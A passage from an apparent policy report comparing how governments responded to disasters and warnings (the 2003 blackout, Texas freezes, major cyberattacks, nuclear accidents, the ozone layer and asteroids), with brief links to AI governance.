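6. Just before 4:06 pm another major line disconnected, because its relay mistook the heavy load for a short circuit. Surges then spread across the region, and within about seven minutes some 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had lost power.

The operators had nearly two hours between the alarm failure and the collapse, but they did not know they were in an emergency. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland might have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted more than 60,000 megawatts.

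The task force blamed the blackout on FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its operators' ignorance of what was happening, its overgrown trees and weak support from regional coordinators. It noted that earlier blackouts, including those of 1996, had several of the same causes. A careful observer would therefore have learned little new about the hazard in 2003, but the blackout drew attention because it cut power to New York, Toronto and Detroit. As with the Exxon Valdez, that attention explains the response better than new information does.

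### Four years to an enforceable rule

The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. A bill to do this was already before Congress, but the law took another two years. Some members wanted to pass the reliability provisions separately, but the bill's sponsors kept them in a broad energy package. The House approved the package in November 2003. In the Senate, 57 members voted to end debate, three short of the 60 required. A major objection was that the bill would have shielded makers of a petrol additive from lawsuits over polluted water.

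President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August 2005. In 2006, federal regulators chose NERC to enforce the standards, and in March 2007 they approved 83 of them. The first became enforceable on 18 June 2007, about 46 months after the blackout, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

NERC and the utilities began making changes before the law required any. NERC started auditing grid operators in 2004 and rewrote its voluntary standards. These changes provided some early protection, although nobody could compel a reluctant company to comply.

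It is hard to tell how much the rules have helped. No blackout of the same size struck the region in the next fifteen years, but such events are rare. If they occur at random and on average once every 38 years (the gap between the 1965 and 2003 blackouts), the chance of fifteen quiet years would be 67% even with no improvement. The new standards were not sufficient. In September 2011 a technician's mistake in Arizona caused a blackout that cut power to about 2.7 million customers, as far away as San Diego, and investigators again found that operators could not see enough of what was happening in neighbouring systems.

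### Texas: advice in 2011, rules in 2021

The new standards did not require power plants to withstand extreme cold. In February 2011 freezing weather shut down plants across Texas, and the state's grid operator cut power to millions of customers in rotating blackouts. Staff from NERC and the federal regulator investigated and recommended insulation, heating and other protection against cold. They also found that Texas officials had given much the same advice after a freeze in December 1989, and that many plant owners had not followed it. NERC responded with guidelines, and winter protection stayed largely voluntary.

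Ten years later, in February 2021, a longer and more widespread freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths. Investigators found that frozen equipment was the largest cause of power plant failures. Fuel shortages were second, mostly because natural gas supplies had failed.

This time the state acted within months. The governor signed a winter-protection law in June 2021, and the first rules required power plants to prepare by 1 December. Rules for gas producers followed in 2022. Plants had to make many of the preparations that investigators had recommended more than ten years earlier.

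The two Texas freezes suggest that a less severe disaster can reveal exactly where a system is weak without getting the weakness fixed. The place, the hazard and the recommended remedy were almost the same in both, and the main differences were how long people went without power and how many died. In 2011 most customers lost electricity for short periods, so engineers learned what would fail, but the outages did too little harm to force the owners to pay for the remedy.

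Legislators in 2021 were responding to more than the severity of the freeze. They knew that officials had given the same advice twice before, which made it harder to call the freeze unforeseeable. This fits O'Donovan's finding that experience builds up over several events.

### Ready proposals and slow installation

The following table compares the measures that came out of these cases. The lag runs from the disaster that finally produced the measure.

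| Measure | Earlier proposal | Compliance date | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim checks on all checked bags | Bag matching, 1996 | 18 January 2002 | 4 months |
| Federal airport screeners | Certified private companies, 1996 | 19 November 2002 | 14 months |
| Reinforced cockpit doors | Early 2001 | April 2003 | 19 months |
| Enforceable grid standards | 1997–98 | 18 June 2007 | 46 months |
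| Winter protection of Texas power plants | 1989 and 2011 | 1 December 2021 | 9 months |

Every measure had a forerunner from before the disaster, but only the interim bag checks, which needed little new equipment, took effect within six months. Other aviation measures took longer because the government had to recruit an airport workforce and airlines had to fit new cockpit doors to thousands of aircraft. On the grid, Congress caused about half of the delay and regulators caused most of the rest.

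The shortest lags also leave out years of earlier preparation. Texas could write winter rules quickly because engineers had already spent years working out what plants needed. Counting from the 1989 freeze, after which officials first recommended such measures, the lag was 32 years. A society facing an unfamiliar hazard would have neither draft rules nor engineering experience, and would probably need longer.

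The measures also closely followed the details of the disasters. Federal screeners looked for the small blades that the old rules had allowed, grid standards covered trees and operator training, and Texas rules covered ice. This approach makes sense for hazards that recur, such as overgrown trees and winter storms, but it works less well against people who study the defences for gaps. Mead warned in 2003 that even the improved airport system could weaken as memories of the attacks faded, and he asked for regular undercover tests. Such tests can expose a weakness before an attacker finds it, but the old system had failed them for more than a decade with little consequence.

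## Case reports: what major cyberattacks changed

Many computer defences take days to put in place, whereas fitting airport scanners or insulating power plants takes months even after a government has decided to do it. An administrator can install an existing patch, or a manager can require staff to log in with a card as well as a password. The delay after a cyberattack therefore depends less on construction than on who has the power to order these defences and whether they use that power.

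### The Morris worm and the first response team

On 2 November 1988 a program written by a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, began copying itself across the Internet, then a research network of fewer than 100,000 machines. By the next morning it had infected thousands. It destroyed no files but slowed many computers badly. GAO (1989) could find no official count of infected machines. Press reports put the number at 6,000, while a Harvard researcher estimated 1,000 to 3,000 and a cost of between $100,000 and $10 million.

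Specialists already knew about the weaknesses that let the Internet worm spread. In an earlier study, researchers had guessed up to 30% of passwords by trying the account name and a few variations. *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), a retrospective from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, cites a 1975 paper that set out principles such as checking every request for access. People at research sites found these precautions inconvenient, and many sites left security to part-time managers.

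During the attack, users did not know whom to tell, and many sites cut themselves off from the network where others were posting fixes. Six days later, two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a permanent response team. Communications of the ACM dates the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, to 14 November, 12 days after the worm appeared. Its coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call.

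CERT could recommend a repair but had no authority to make anyone write or install one, and GAO found that getting this done was often the difficulty. More than a month after the worm, several computer makers had reportedly still not supplied corrections for the holes it had used. In November and December, intruders entered several sites, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, through a different hole that Berkeley programmers had corrected in October. Livermore had installed the correction where it could, but the maker of its other computers had not yet issued one.

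GAO's experts thought a few changes could have made the worm erase files. Specialists took this near miss seriously, perhaps because so many had spent two days fighting the worm, but they acted mainly on the problem they had just experienced, poor coordination. At a House hearing in July 1989, a GAO official said that security had improved since the attack but the network was still vulnerable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*.

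### The worms of 2001–03 and Microsoft

The worms Code Red and Nimda attacked Microsoft products in 2001. Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers on 19 July, and Nimda followed in September. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls that the worms made some customers reconsider using the company's web-server software. He belonged to a small team that had been teaching programmers to write safer code but could not reach enough of them. That December he spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates and gave him a copy of his new book on the subject.

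On 15 January 2002, about four months after Nimda, Gates told all Microsoft employees that security would take precedence over new features. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as the company's third security initiative in a year, but expected it to do better than the others because it came from the top of the company. The Register, which printed the memo, suspected it was a public-relations exercise. In February the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system and spent a month training staff and looking for flaws (Cherry, 2002, *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*).

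This is close to Kingdon's account, with Howard as the policy entrepreneur, except that a single executive, Gates, could open the policy window and act on it without needing a majority. He had a reason to act because customers might leave.

Microsoft later counted the serious security bulletins issued in the first 320 days after release. Windows 2000 had 40, and Windows Server 2003, the first server system to go through the review, had nine. Microsoft chose this measure itself, and bulletins cover only the flaws that somebody found. The review also missed important flaws, including the one that the Blaster worm exploited in August 2003. But the process became permanent. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes mandatory training and a final review of products by a team independent of their developers.

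Better new software did little for customers who had not patched the software they already had. Microsoft had released patches about six months before the Slammer worm of January 2003 and about four weeks before Blaster. Three days after Blaster began to spread, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Bekker, 2003) reported that Microsoft planned to turn the firewall on by default in new copies of Windows. Existing users got this change a year later. According to Microsoft's *Sasser Worm Anniversary & MSRC Learnings* (2005), recovery took 38 days after Blaster but only five after Sasser, a similar worm, in 2004. The company credited its drills, although the two worms were not identical and some customers had strengthened their defences in between.

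Slammer spread too fast for drills to have helped much. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Three of the researchers had earlier predicted such fast worms in theoretical work. Slammer disrupted cash machines and flights but carried no destructive instructions, so its victims could recover and improve their defences. If it had been built to destroy data, only protection already in place could have saved the vulnerable machines.

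### The Office of Personnel Management, 2015

On 4 June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the US government's personnel records, disclosed that intruders had stolen data on about 4 million people. The total later passed 22 million people, and the stolen data included background investigations for security clearances.

OPM's inspector general had been reporting weak security since 2007. In November 2014 he found 11 major systems running without valid security authorisation and advised the agency to consider shutting them down. None of OPM's 47 major applications required staff to log in with their government identity card, although a presidential directive had ordered a common card in 2004 and the White House had told agencies in 2011 to use it for logins.

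OPM had also had a near miss in March 2014, when it discovered an intrusion. It watched the intruders for two months and then expelled them, but did not notice that someone else had entered with a contractor's credentials a few weeks before the expulsion. According to Federal Times' *Cyber sprint increases use of two-factor authentication* (2015), the lack of a second login check was one of the main reasons intruders could get usable data out with such credentials.

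On 12 June the White House budget office, OMB, began a 30-day "cybersecurity sprint" across the government. Agencies had to correct critical flaws, reduce the number of privileged users, who have unusually wide access, and use strong authentication, meaning a card or one-time code on top of the usual login. Federal News Network's *In Focus* gives OMB's figures for civilian agencies:

| Users | Strong authentication before | After |
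|---|---|---|
| All users | 42% | 72% |
| Privileged users | 33% | Nearly 75% |

The share of all users without this protection fell from 58% to 28%, though the "before" figures came from the previous quarterly reports, so some of the improvement may have happened before the sprint began. Defense Daily's *OMB Releases Cyber Sprint Results* reported that only 14 of 24 agencies reached the target of protecting 75% of all users. Still, many agencies did within about 38 days of the disclosure what they had failed to do in years, which suggests that neither the technology nor its price had been the main obstacle.

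The improvement at OPM lasted. In November 2025 the OPM Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the agency had strong authentication for its ordinary users but had still not set secure configurations for all its systems, a task the breach had not drawn attention to. None of this could recover the stolen records. OPM also spent $133 million on relief for the victims, through a contract to monitor for misuse of their identities.

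### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released a destructive program, NotPetya, through Ukrainian accounting software. It soon spread to multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion and called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. *Pirates without Borders*, by the economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, later found that losses among the victims' customers multiplied the initial fall in profits fourfold.

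NotPetya followed recent warnings. In March, Microsoft had issued a patch for one of the flaws NotPetya used. In May, another worm, WannaCry, had used the same flaw to disrupt British hospitals. Attackers had also cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015. Installing Microsoft's patch would have closed one route, but NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords.

The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. The United States imposed sanctions in March and charged six Russian officers in October 2020. These measures might deter attackers, but they did not require companies such as Merck or Maersk to improve their defences. The European Union's main cybersecurity directive dated from 2016, before the attack, and Congress passed no comparable law in response. NotPetya therefore led to no new safety requirement that an auditor could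 check.

Insurers changed their rules more clearly than governments did. Merck's insurers refused to pay for its losses from NotPetya, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and lost in the New Jersey courts. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from cyber policies, which shifted more of the risk of another such attack to their customers.

### SolarWinds and Executive Order 14028

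In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that spies had tampered with an update to network-management software made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the update. The spies, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, used this and other routes to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They mostly read and copied information, so few people outside those organisations noticed.

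Before the SolarWinds breach was disclosed, GAO had examined how 23 civilian agencies managed the risk of buying compromised technology. None had adopted all seven practices it considered fundamental, and 14 had adopted none. GAO's public report came out two days after the disclosure.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, 150 days after the disclosure. It gave agencies another 180 days to encrypt their data and adopt multi-factor authentication, the kind of login the 2015 sprint had promoted. The response lag for those measures was about 11 months even if every agency met its deadline. The order also required officials to write security standards for software suppliers and agencies to keep better records of their network activity, and it created a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents.

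In April 2024 GAO found that officials had completed 49 of the order's 55 leadership and oversight tasks, many of which involved writing plans and guidance. But a GAO audit the previous December found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the required standard for activity records, which investigators need to trace an intrusion. Three years after SolarWinds, most agencies would have struggled to fully reconstruct a similar attack. The review board never examined SolarWinds, although the order had named it as the board's first subject.

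### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

On 7 May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. The company carries nearly half the fuel that the American East Coast uses. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, found no sign that the criminals had reached the systems that control the pipeline. Colonial disconnected some of these systems as a precaution and stopped all deliveries for several days. Drivers queued for petrol across the south-east, and many filling stations ran out.

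*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Gordon, 2021), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists earlier warnings. GAO had called protecting critical computer systems a government-wide high risk since 2003. In 2018 and 2019 it made 15 recommendations on pipeline security to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipelines as well as airports. TSA agreed and had carried out 12 by June 2021, but its plan for responding to pipeline incidents dated from 2010, and its security guidelines were voluntary.

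TSA could have acted sooner. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines* points out that in 2007 Congress allowed TSA to regulate pipeline security. TSA preferred to cooperate with the industry. After the attack, it used an emergency power from 2001 that let it skip the public consultation required for an ordinary rule.

The first directive took effect on 28 May, 21 days after Colonial discovered the attack. According to the Federal Register's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), companies had to report incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator who was always available, and assess their own weaknesses. These measures gave the government information but did not by themselves make pipelines harder to attack. A second directive on 20 July, 74 days after the attack, required operators to strengthen their defences,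 and they needed further time to comply. DWT (2021), a law firm, noted that both directives covered only pipelines TSA considered critical and left many others under voluntary guidelines.

After companies complained that the second directive was too rigid, TSA rewrote it in 2022 to let them choose how to reach a required result. In September 2023 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general said that TSA needed to track companies' compliance better and follow up on it. TSA did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024, three and a half years after the attack.

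### Why petrol queues mattered more than $10 billion

The four responses were not proportional to the damage or to the skill of the attackers. NotPetya cost the most and led to almost no new protection. SolarWinds was the most sophisticated intrusion into the government, but the order that followed took five months. The Colonial attack was an ordinary crime in which the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, but it led to compulsory rules for a private industry in three weeks.

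| Attack | What most Americans noticed | First required protection | Who had to comply | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | News of stolen records, and letters to victims | Strong authentication | Federal agencies | 38 days to the end of the sprint |
| NotPetya | Very little | None | Nobody | None |
| SolarWinds | Very little | Multi-factor authentication and encryption | Federal agencies | About 11 months |
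| Colonial | Petrol shortages | Incident reporting, then hardening | Critical pipelines | 21 days for reporting, at least 74 for hardening |

An earlier case in the pipeline industry makes the role of visible disruption clearer. Between 2011 and 2013, Chinese state hackers broke into a number of American gas pipeline companies. US officials concluded that the intruders wanted to be able to damage pipelines in future, which in one respect made the intrusions more alarming than the Colonial attack. Unlike that attack, though, they did not stop people buying petrol. TSA already regulated the industry and had the same legal powers it had at the time of Colonial, and the government sent the industry confidential warnings, but the guidelines stayed voluntary. CISA and the FBI published a full account only on 20 July 2021, the day of TSA's second directive.

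By 2021, ransomware had also become common, SolarWinds was still in the news, and a new administration was more willing to regulate. The Colonial attack may have been the last of several pushes, as in O'Donovan's account of policy windows.

Disruption also seems to prompt action much faster when an official can already issue orders. The OPM breach interrupted nobody's daily life, but the White House could command its own agencies and did so within eight days. In February 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, left pharmacies and hospitals unable to bill insurers for weeks. It was at least as disruptive as the Colonial shutdown, but the health department had no comparable emergency procedure ready and took ten months just to propose stronger security rules. NotPetya's victims had no single regulator, so probably no official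 could respond quickly, and there was probably no public demanding action either.

### What companies do after their own breach

A breach can lead a company to spend more on security even when no new law requires it. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared job advertisements from breached companies with those from companies that had not yet had a breach. After a breach, the chance that a company advertised a cybersecurity job rose by about two percentage points. The extra advertisements for cybersecurity, public-relations and legal staff implied about $62,000 in additional yearly wages per company.

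The companies reacted only slightly. Many looked for public-relations staff before security staff, much as governments prefer to repair visible harm. Job advertisements don't cover software, consultants or extra work by existing employees, so total security spending may have risen more than the advertisements suggest. Comparing the companies with their competitors would help show why they reacted, because companies that were learning about the hazard, rather than answering angry customers, would respond almost as strongly to a competitor's breach as to their own.

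Security spending may also be less effective when it comes after a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that health organisations which invested before a breach had fewer later security failures than those which invested after one. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of investing early, because well-run organisations may be more likely both to invest early and to avoid breaches. The study also found that early investment helped less when outside pressure had forced it, which suggests that the spending a rule produces is a poor measure of how well the rule works.

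### Measures that governments withdrew

In autumn 2024 news organisations reported that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into major American telephone companies. The hackers had obtained call records and some conversations, including those of people in both presidential campaigns, without interrupting customers' phone service. On 16 January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already obliged carriers to secure their networks, and it proposed that they certify their security plans every year.

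The FCC withdrew both the ruling and the proposal by two votes to one on 20 November 2025, ten months after issuing them. Its new majority argued that the ruling had misread the law and that carriers had agreed to strengthen their networks voluntarily. The dissenting commissioner replied that voluntary cooperation could not replace enforceable duties. Carriers may well have improved their security, but the FCC had given up its simplest way to force a reluctant carrier to improve.

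In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had not finished investigating Salt Typhoon. The investigation stopped. In aviation, by contrast, a permanent agency investigates accidents regardless of who is president.

The software rules that followed SolarWinds lasted longer. From 2022, OMB required federal suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. In June 2025, President Trump cancelled a plan to make them submit proof. In January 2026, OMB withdrew the general requirement, which it called burdensome, and let each agency decide what to ask for. An attestation is only a promise, so ending the requirement may have weakened security less than it seems. But Executive Order 14028 was meant to set a common standard that suppliers could not negotiate agency by agency.

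Fading public attention only partly explains these reversals. Control of the government also changed, and the new officials objected to the rules on legal and cost grounds. The measures were easy to undo because they rested on decisions by the president or a regulator rather than on new laws. Laws are harder to repeal but slower to take effect. In March 2022 Congress passed an act requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but the requirement could not take effect until CISA issued a detailed rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and postponed the rule to May 2026.

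Protections built into everyday work have lasted longer than some of the orders. OPM's staff were still using strong authentication ten years after the sprint, and Microsoft its secure development process twenty years after Gates's memo. By then, dropping these practices would have meant changing systems and habits, whereas an agency can withdraw a requirement with a vote or a memorandum.

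## Comparisons: action without a disaster, and disasters without action

Most of the cases so far start with a disaster and then look at the earlier warnings. This can make governments look more dependent on disasters than they are, because nobody holds an inquiry into a disaster that didn't happen. A fairer comparison also includes false alarms, hazards that governments dealt with early, and disasters that changed little.

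### Warnings that no disaster followed

Suppose scientists issue 100 prominent warnings, of which 60 are true. The government acts on 30 of the true ones and prevents the harm. It ignores the other 30, and disasters follow. A historian who starts from the disasters will find an ignored warning before all 30, although the government heeded half of the true warnings. She will also miss the false alarms. If the government also ignored 30 of the 40 false warnings, it was right in half of the 60 cases where it ignored a warning.

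Experiments support Wohlstetter's remark about Pearl Harbor that warnings look clear only in hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told different groups different endings. People who were told an ending rated it as more likely than people who were told none, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending.

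The best-known collection of ignored warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Every case in its first volume (2001) was a hazard on which governments acted too late. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and accepted only four as needless precaution. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and another third were still scientifically unresolved.

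Four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had regulated the supposed hazard and scientists had since become highly confident that it was harmless. They therefore left out alarms that regulators ignored, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. This makes sense for a study of overregulation, but a historian of ignored warnings needs to count those alarms.

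The sociologist Allan Mazur studied warnings instead. He examined 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings (58%) valid, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agency or a campaigning group. The amount of news coverage made no difference to how often they were true. His list includes only warnings that became controversies, so it can't show how many true warnings nobody noticed. Still, he judged that about four in ten of these prominent warnings weren't valid, so a government could reasonably have doubted some of them.

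One of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms shows the risks of acting early. In January 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918–19, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme after reports of a rare nerve disorder. The epidemic never came, and the head of the Center for Disease Control, who had pressed for the programme, lost his job.

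The decision was easier to defend in March 1976 than it seemed a year later. The influenza pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, spending $135 million on the programme was worthwhile if the chance of an epidemic was above about 4%. This calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, which officials did not foresee. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer signal, but the programme's supporters feared that distribution would take too long.

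Successful prevention is just as hard to recognise. Before 2000, American organisations spent roughly $100 billion correcting computer programs that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, which could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger had been exaggerated. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy, had few failures too. This suggests the danger was exaggerated to some extent, although those countries relied less on computers and could use software that others had already corrected.

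### Three nuclear accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island did too little harm outside the plant for researchers to measure. American regulators still required better operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. The industry's decline had begun before the accident. Hansen and Tickner point out that by late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 projects, mostly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

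No treaty followed. Instead, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments cooperate on nuclear matters, published voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on helping other countries in a nuclear emergency and on warning them about radiation that might cross their borders.

The reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. Workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted one convention on early notification of accidents and another on emergency assistance. Both drew on earlier guidelines, so the case fits Kingdon's account, in which a disaster can prompt governments to adopt a proposal that already exists.

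Both conventions cover what governments do after an accident, so they are preparedness and relief rather than hardening, and neither made a reactor less likely to explode. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of the plants until 1994, and it carries no penalties.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, far above the height the plant was built to withstand. The European Environment Agency's collection attributes the disaster to a wider habit of relying on calculated probabilities and failing to plan for a series of failures beyond what designers had assumed.

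After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's members agreed on an action plan within six months, but it was not binding. Switzerland later proposed a treaty amendment that would have pushed countries to upgrade old reactors as well as new ones. The United States and Russia opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. Some countries went further on their own. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) also lists Germany's decision to close all its reactors. Germany had extended their lives only months before the accident, but it could return to an older plan to close them.

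### Which conditions matter?

Writers on AI governance have used cases like these to identify five conditions for an international agreement: a suitable institution already exists, everyone can see what caused the harm, the harm crosses borders, the main countries' interests align, and somebody has a solution ready.

The IAEA existed before all three accidents, and the cause of each was clear enough. These conditions may have been necessary, but they can't explain why only Chernobyl led quickly to treaties. Cross-border harm explains more, since Chernobyl contaminated farmland in many countries while most of the harm from Fukushima stayed in Japan. But governments in 2011 also had fewer inexpensive measures left to agree on, because the treaties on warning and assistance already existed and the remaining proposal would have made governments pay for work on old reactors.

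Three cases are too few to test five conditions. Suppose a condition has nothing to do with treaties and has a 50% chance of holding in any given case. It still has a one in eight chance of holding for Chernobyl and failing for the other two accidents. With five such conditions, the chance that at least one fits all three cases is 49%.

The research institute Chatham House proposes a similar list but puts more emphasis on how leaders describe a crisis and who has the authority to act. It contrasts the financial crisis of 2007–08, when central banks, finance ministries and the G20 could all respond, with COVID-19, when governments disputed the virus's origin and competed for vaccines. COVID-19 harmed every major country, so cross-border harm alone is not enough to produce a coordinated response. Treaties are also a narrow measure of success. The main international result of the financial crisis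 was a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold, which have no legal force in a country until it adopts them.

Clear attribution may matter less than the list implies, as the purchase of bomb detectors after TWA 800 suggested. Mad cow disease may be another example. It came from feeding cattle the remains of other animals and had nothing to do with genetically modified crops, but AI Impacts lists the scandal among the events that strengthened European opposition to those crops.

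### The ozone layer

The strongest example of governments acting on a warning concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases rise into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A separate theory held that chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. The United States banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978 (Morrisette 1989, *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*), before anyone had shown that the ozone layer was thinning.

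British scientists reported in May 1985 that springtime ozone over one Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Formal negotiations on a treaty began in December 1986, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol nine months later, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). From these dates alone, the treaty looks like another response to a shock.

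Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, rejects that reading. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, he told the Senate that the treaty was preventive rather than a response to harm. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. *Ozone Depletion*, a volume written soon after the signing, likewise records that nobody cited the hole as a reason for the protocol, because scientists had not agreed on its cause.

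The ozone hole may have influenced delegates even though they kept it out of the official argument. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023) traces how NASA's coloured maps of the hole spread through newspapers, television and Senate hearings from late 1985. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who led the international assessments, showed such pictures to delegates in Montreal. One delegate compared this to evidence that a judge strikes from the record after the jury has heard it. Grevsmühl and Briday concede that nobody can measure the effect, and that press coverage of the ozone issue was fairly light even in the United States.

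In March 1985, two months before the British paper reported the ozone hole, twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, a general agreement to protect the ozone layer. Governments also decided then to resume work on a protocol and aimed to finish it within two years. The hole's discovery cannot have caused either step, although AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention as a result of it.

The ozone hole only partly meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Its discovery was sudden and rare, and it revealed possible future harm, but the ozone loss had grown over several years above a continent with no permanent population. Ozone was also already on the diplomatic agenda, though the discovery probably helped the talks along and may have made the treaty stronger.

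Even here, governments agreed to only partial controls on the basis of a theory. The 1987 text required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade. In March 1988 an international panel reported that measurements showed ozone had already declined over North America, Europe and Asia, and that CFCs were to blame. Governments then agreed to phase out the chemicals completely and, as Benedick reports, extended the controls from eight chemicals to more than 90.

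They were also fortunate that the theory existed. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect, and then the springtime ozone collapsed. A planner who relied only on past ozone levels would have grown more confident every year that the ozone was safe, until the damage began.

### Asteroids

No large asteroid has struck a populated area in recorded history, but governments pay astronomers to look for those that might. The case for this search rests almost entirely on calculation. If an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth once every 500,000 years and would kill a quarter of a population of 6 billion, the average toll is 3,000 deaths a year. In experiments, people take this kind of described risk seriously when they believe the odds.

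Interest in asteroid impacts grew after 1980, when scientists proposed that one had killed the dinosaurs. Congress asked NASA to study the problem in 1990. In July 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth, and a House committee asked for a survey plan the same month. In 1998 NASA accepted a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that goal only slightly late.

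The Jupiter impacts harmed nobody, but like the ozone hole, they made a calculated risk visible. The survey was also unusually easy to approve. It cost only a few million dollars a year, and no industry stood to lose from it. Most of the asteroids it found proved harmless, so the estimated risk fell without anyone having to deflect one.

Progress was slower on a more expensive goal. In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of asteroids wider than 140 metres, which could destroy a city or a region. NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline. Its yearly budget for the work rose from $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012. In February 2013 a much smaller object exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured about 1,500 people, and by 2014 the budget had reached $40 million. This survivable disaster may have helped, but the budget had already grown about fivefold before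 it and only doubled afterwards.

### When governments act early

DeLeo argues in *Anticipatory Policymaking* that theories of policy built around existing harms miss "anticipatory problems", which people expect to arise in future and whose possible effects are alarming enough to cause debate now. He studied American policy on nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming.

Congress treated the three differently. In 2003 it passed a nanotechnology law that mainly funded research but also provided for studying the field's social and environmental effects. From 2005 it spent billions of dollars preparing for pandemic influenza, although avian influenza had killed nobody in the United States. On global warming, the House passed a bill to limit emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

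Cost and opposition explain this order better than the size of the danger does. Researchers and companies welcomed the nanotechnology money, and vaccine makers gained from the influenza plan, whereas limits on emissions would have cost established industries heavily. The CFC treaty fits this pattern less well. Grevsmühl and Briday note that the largest American producers opposed a binding agreement until the last months and had not yet worked out exact substitutes. But unlike coal companies, they could still expect to sell whatever replaced their product.

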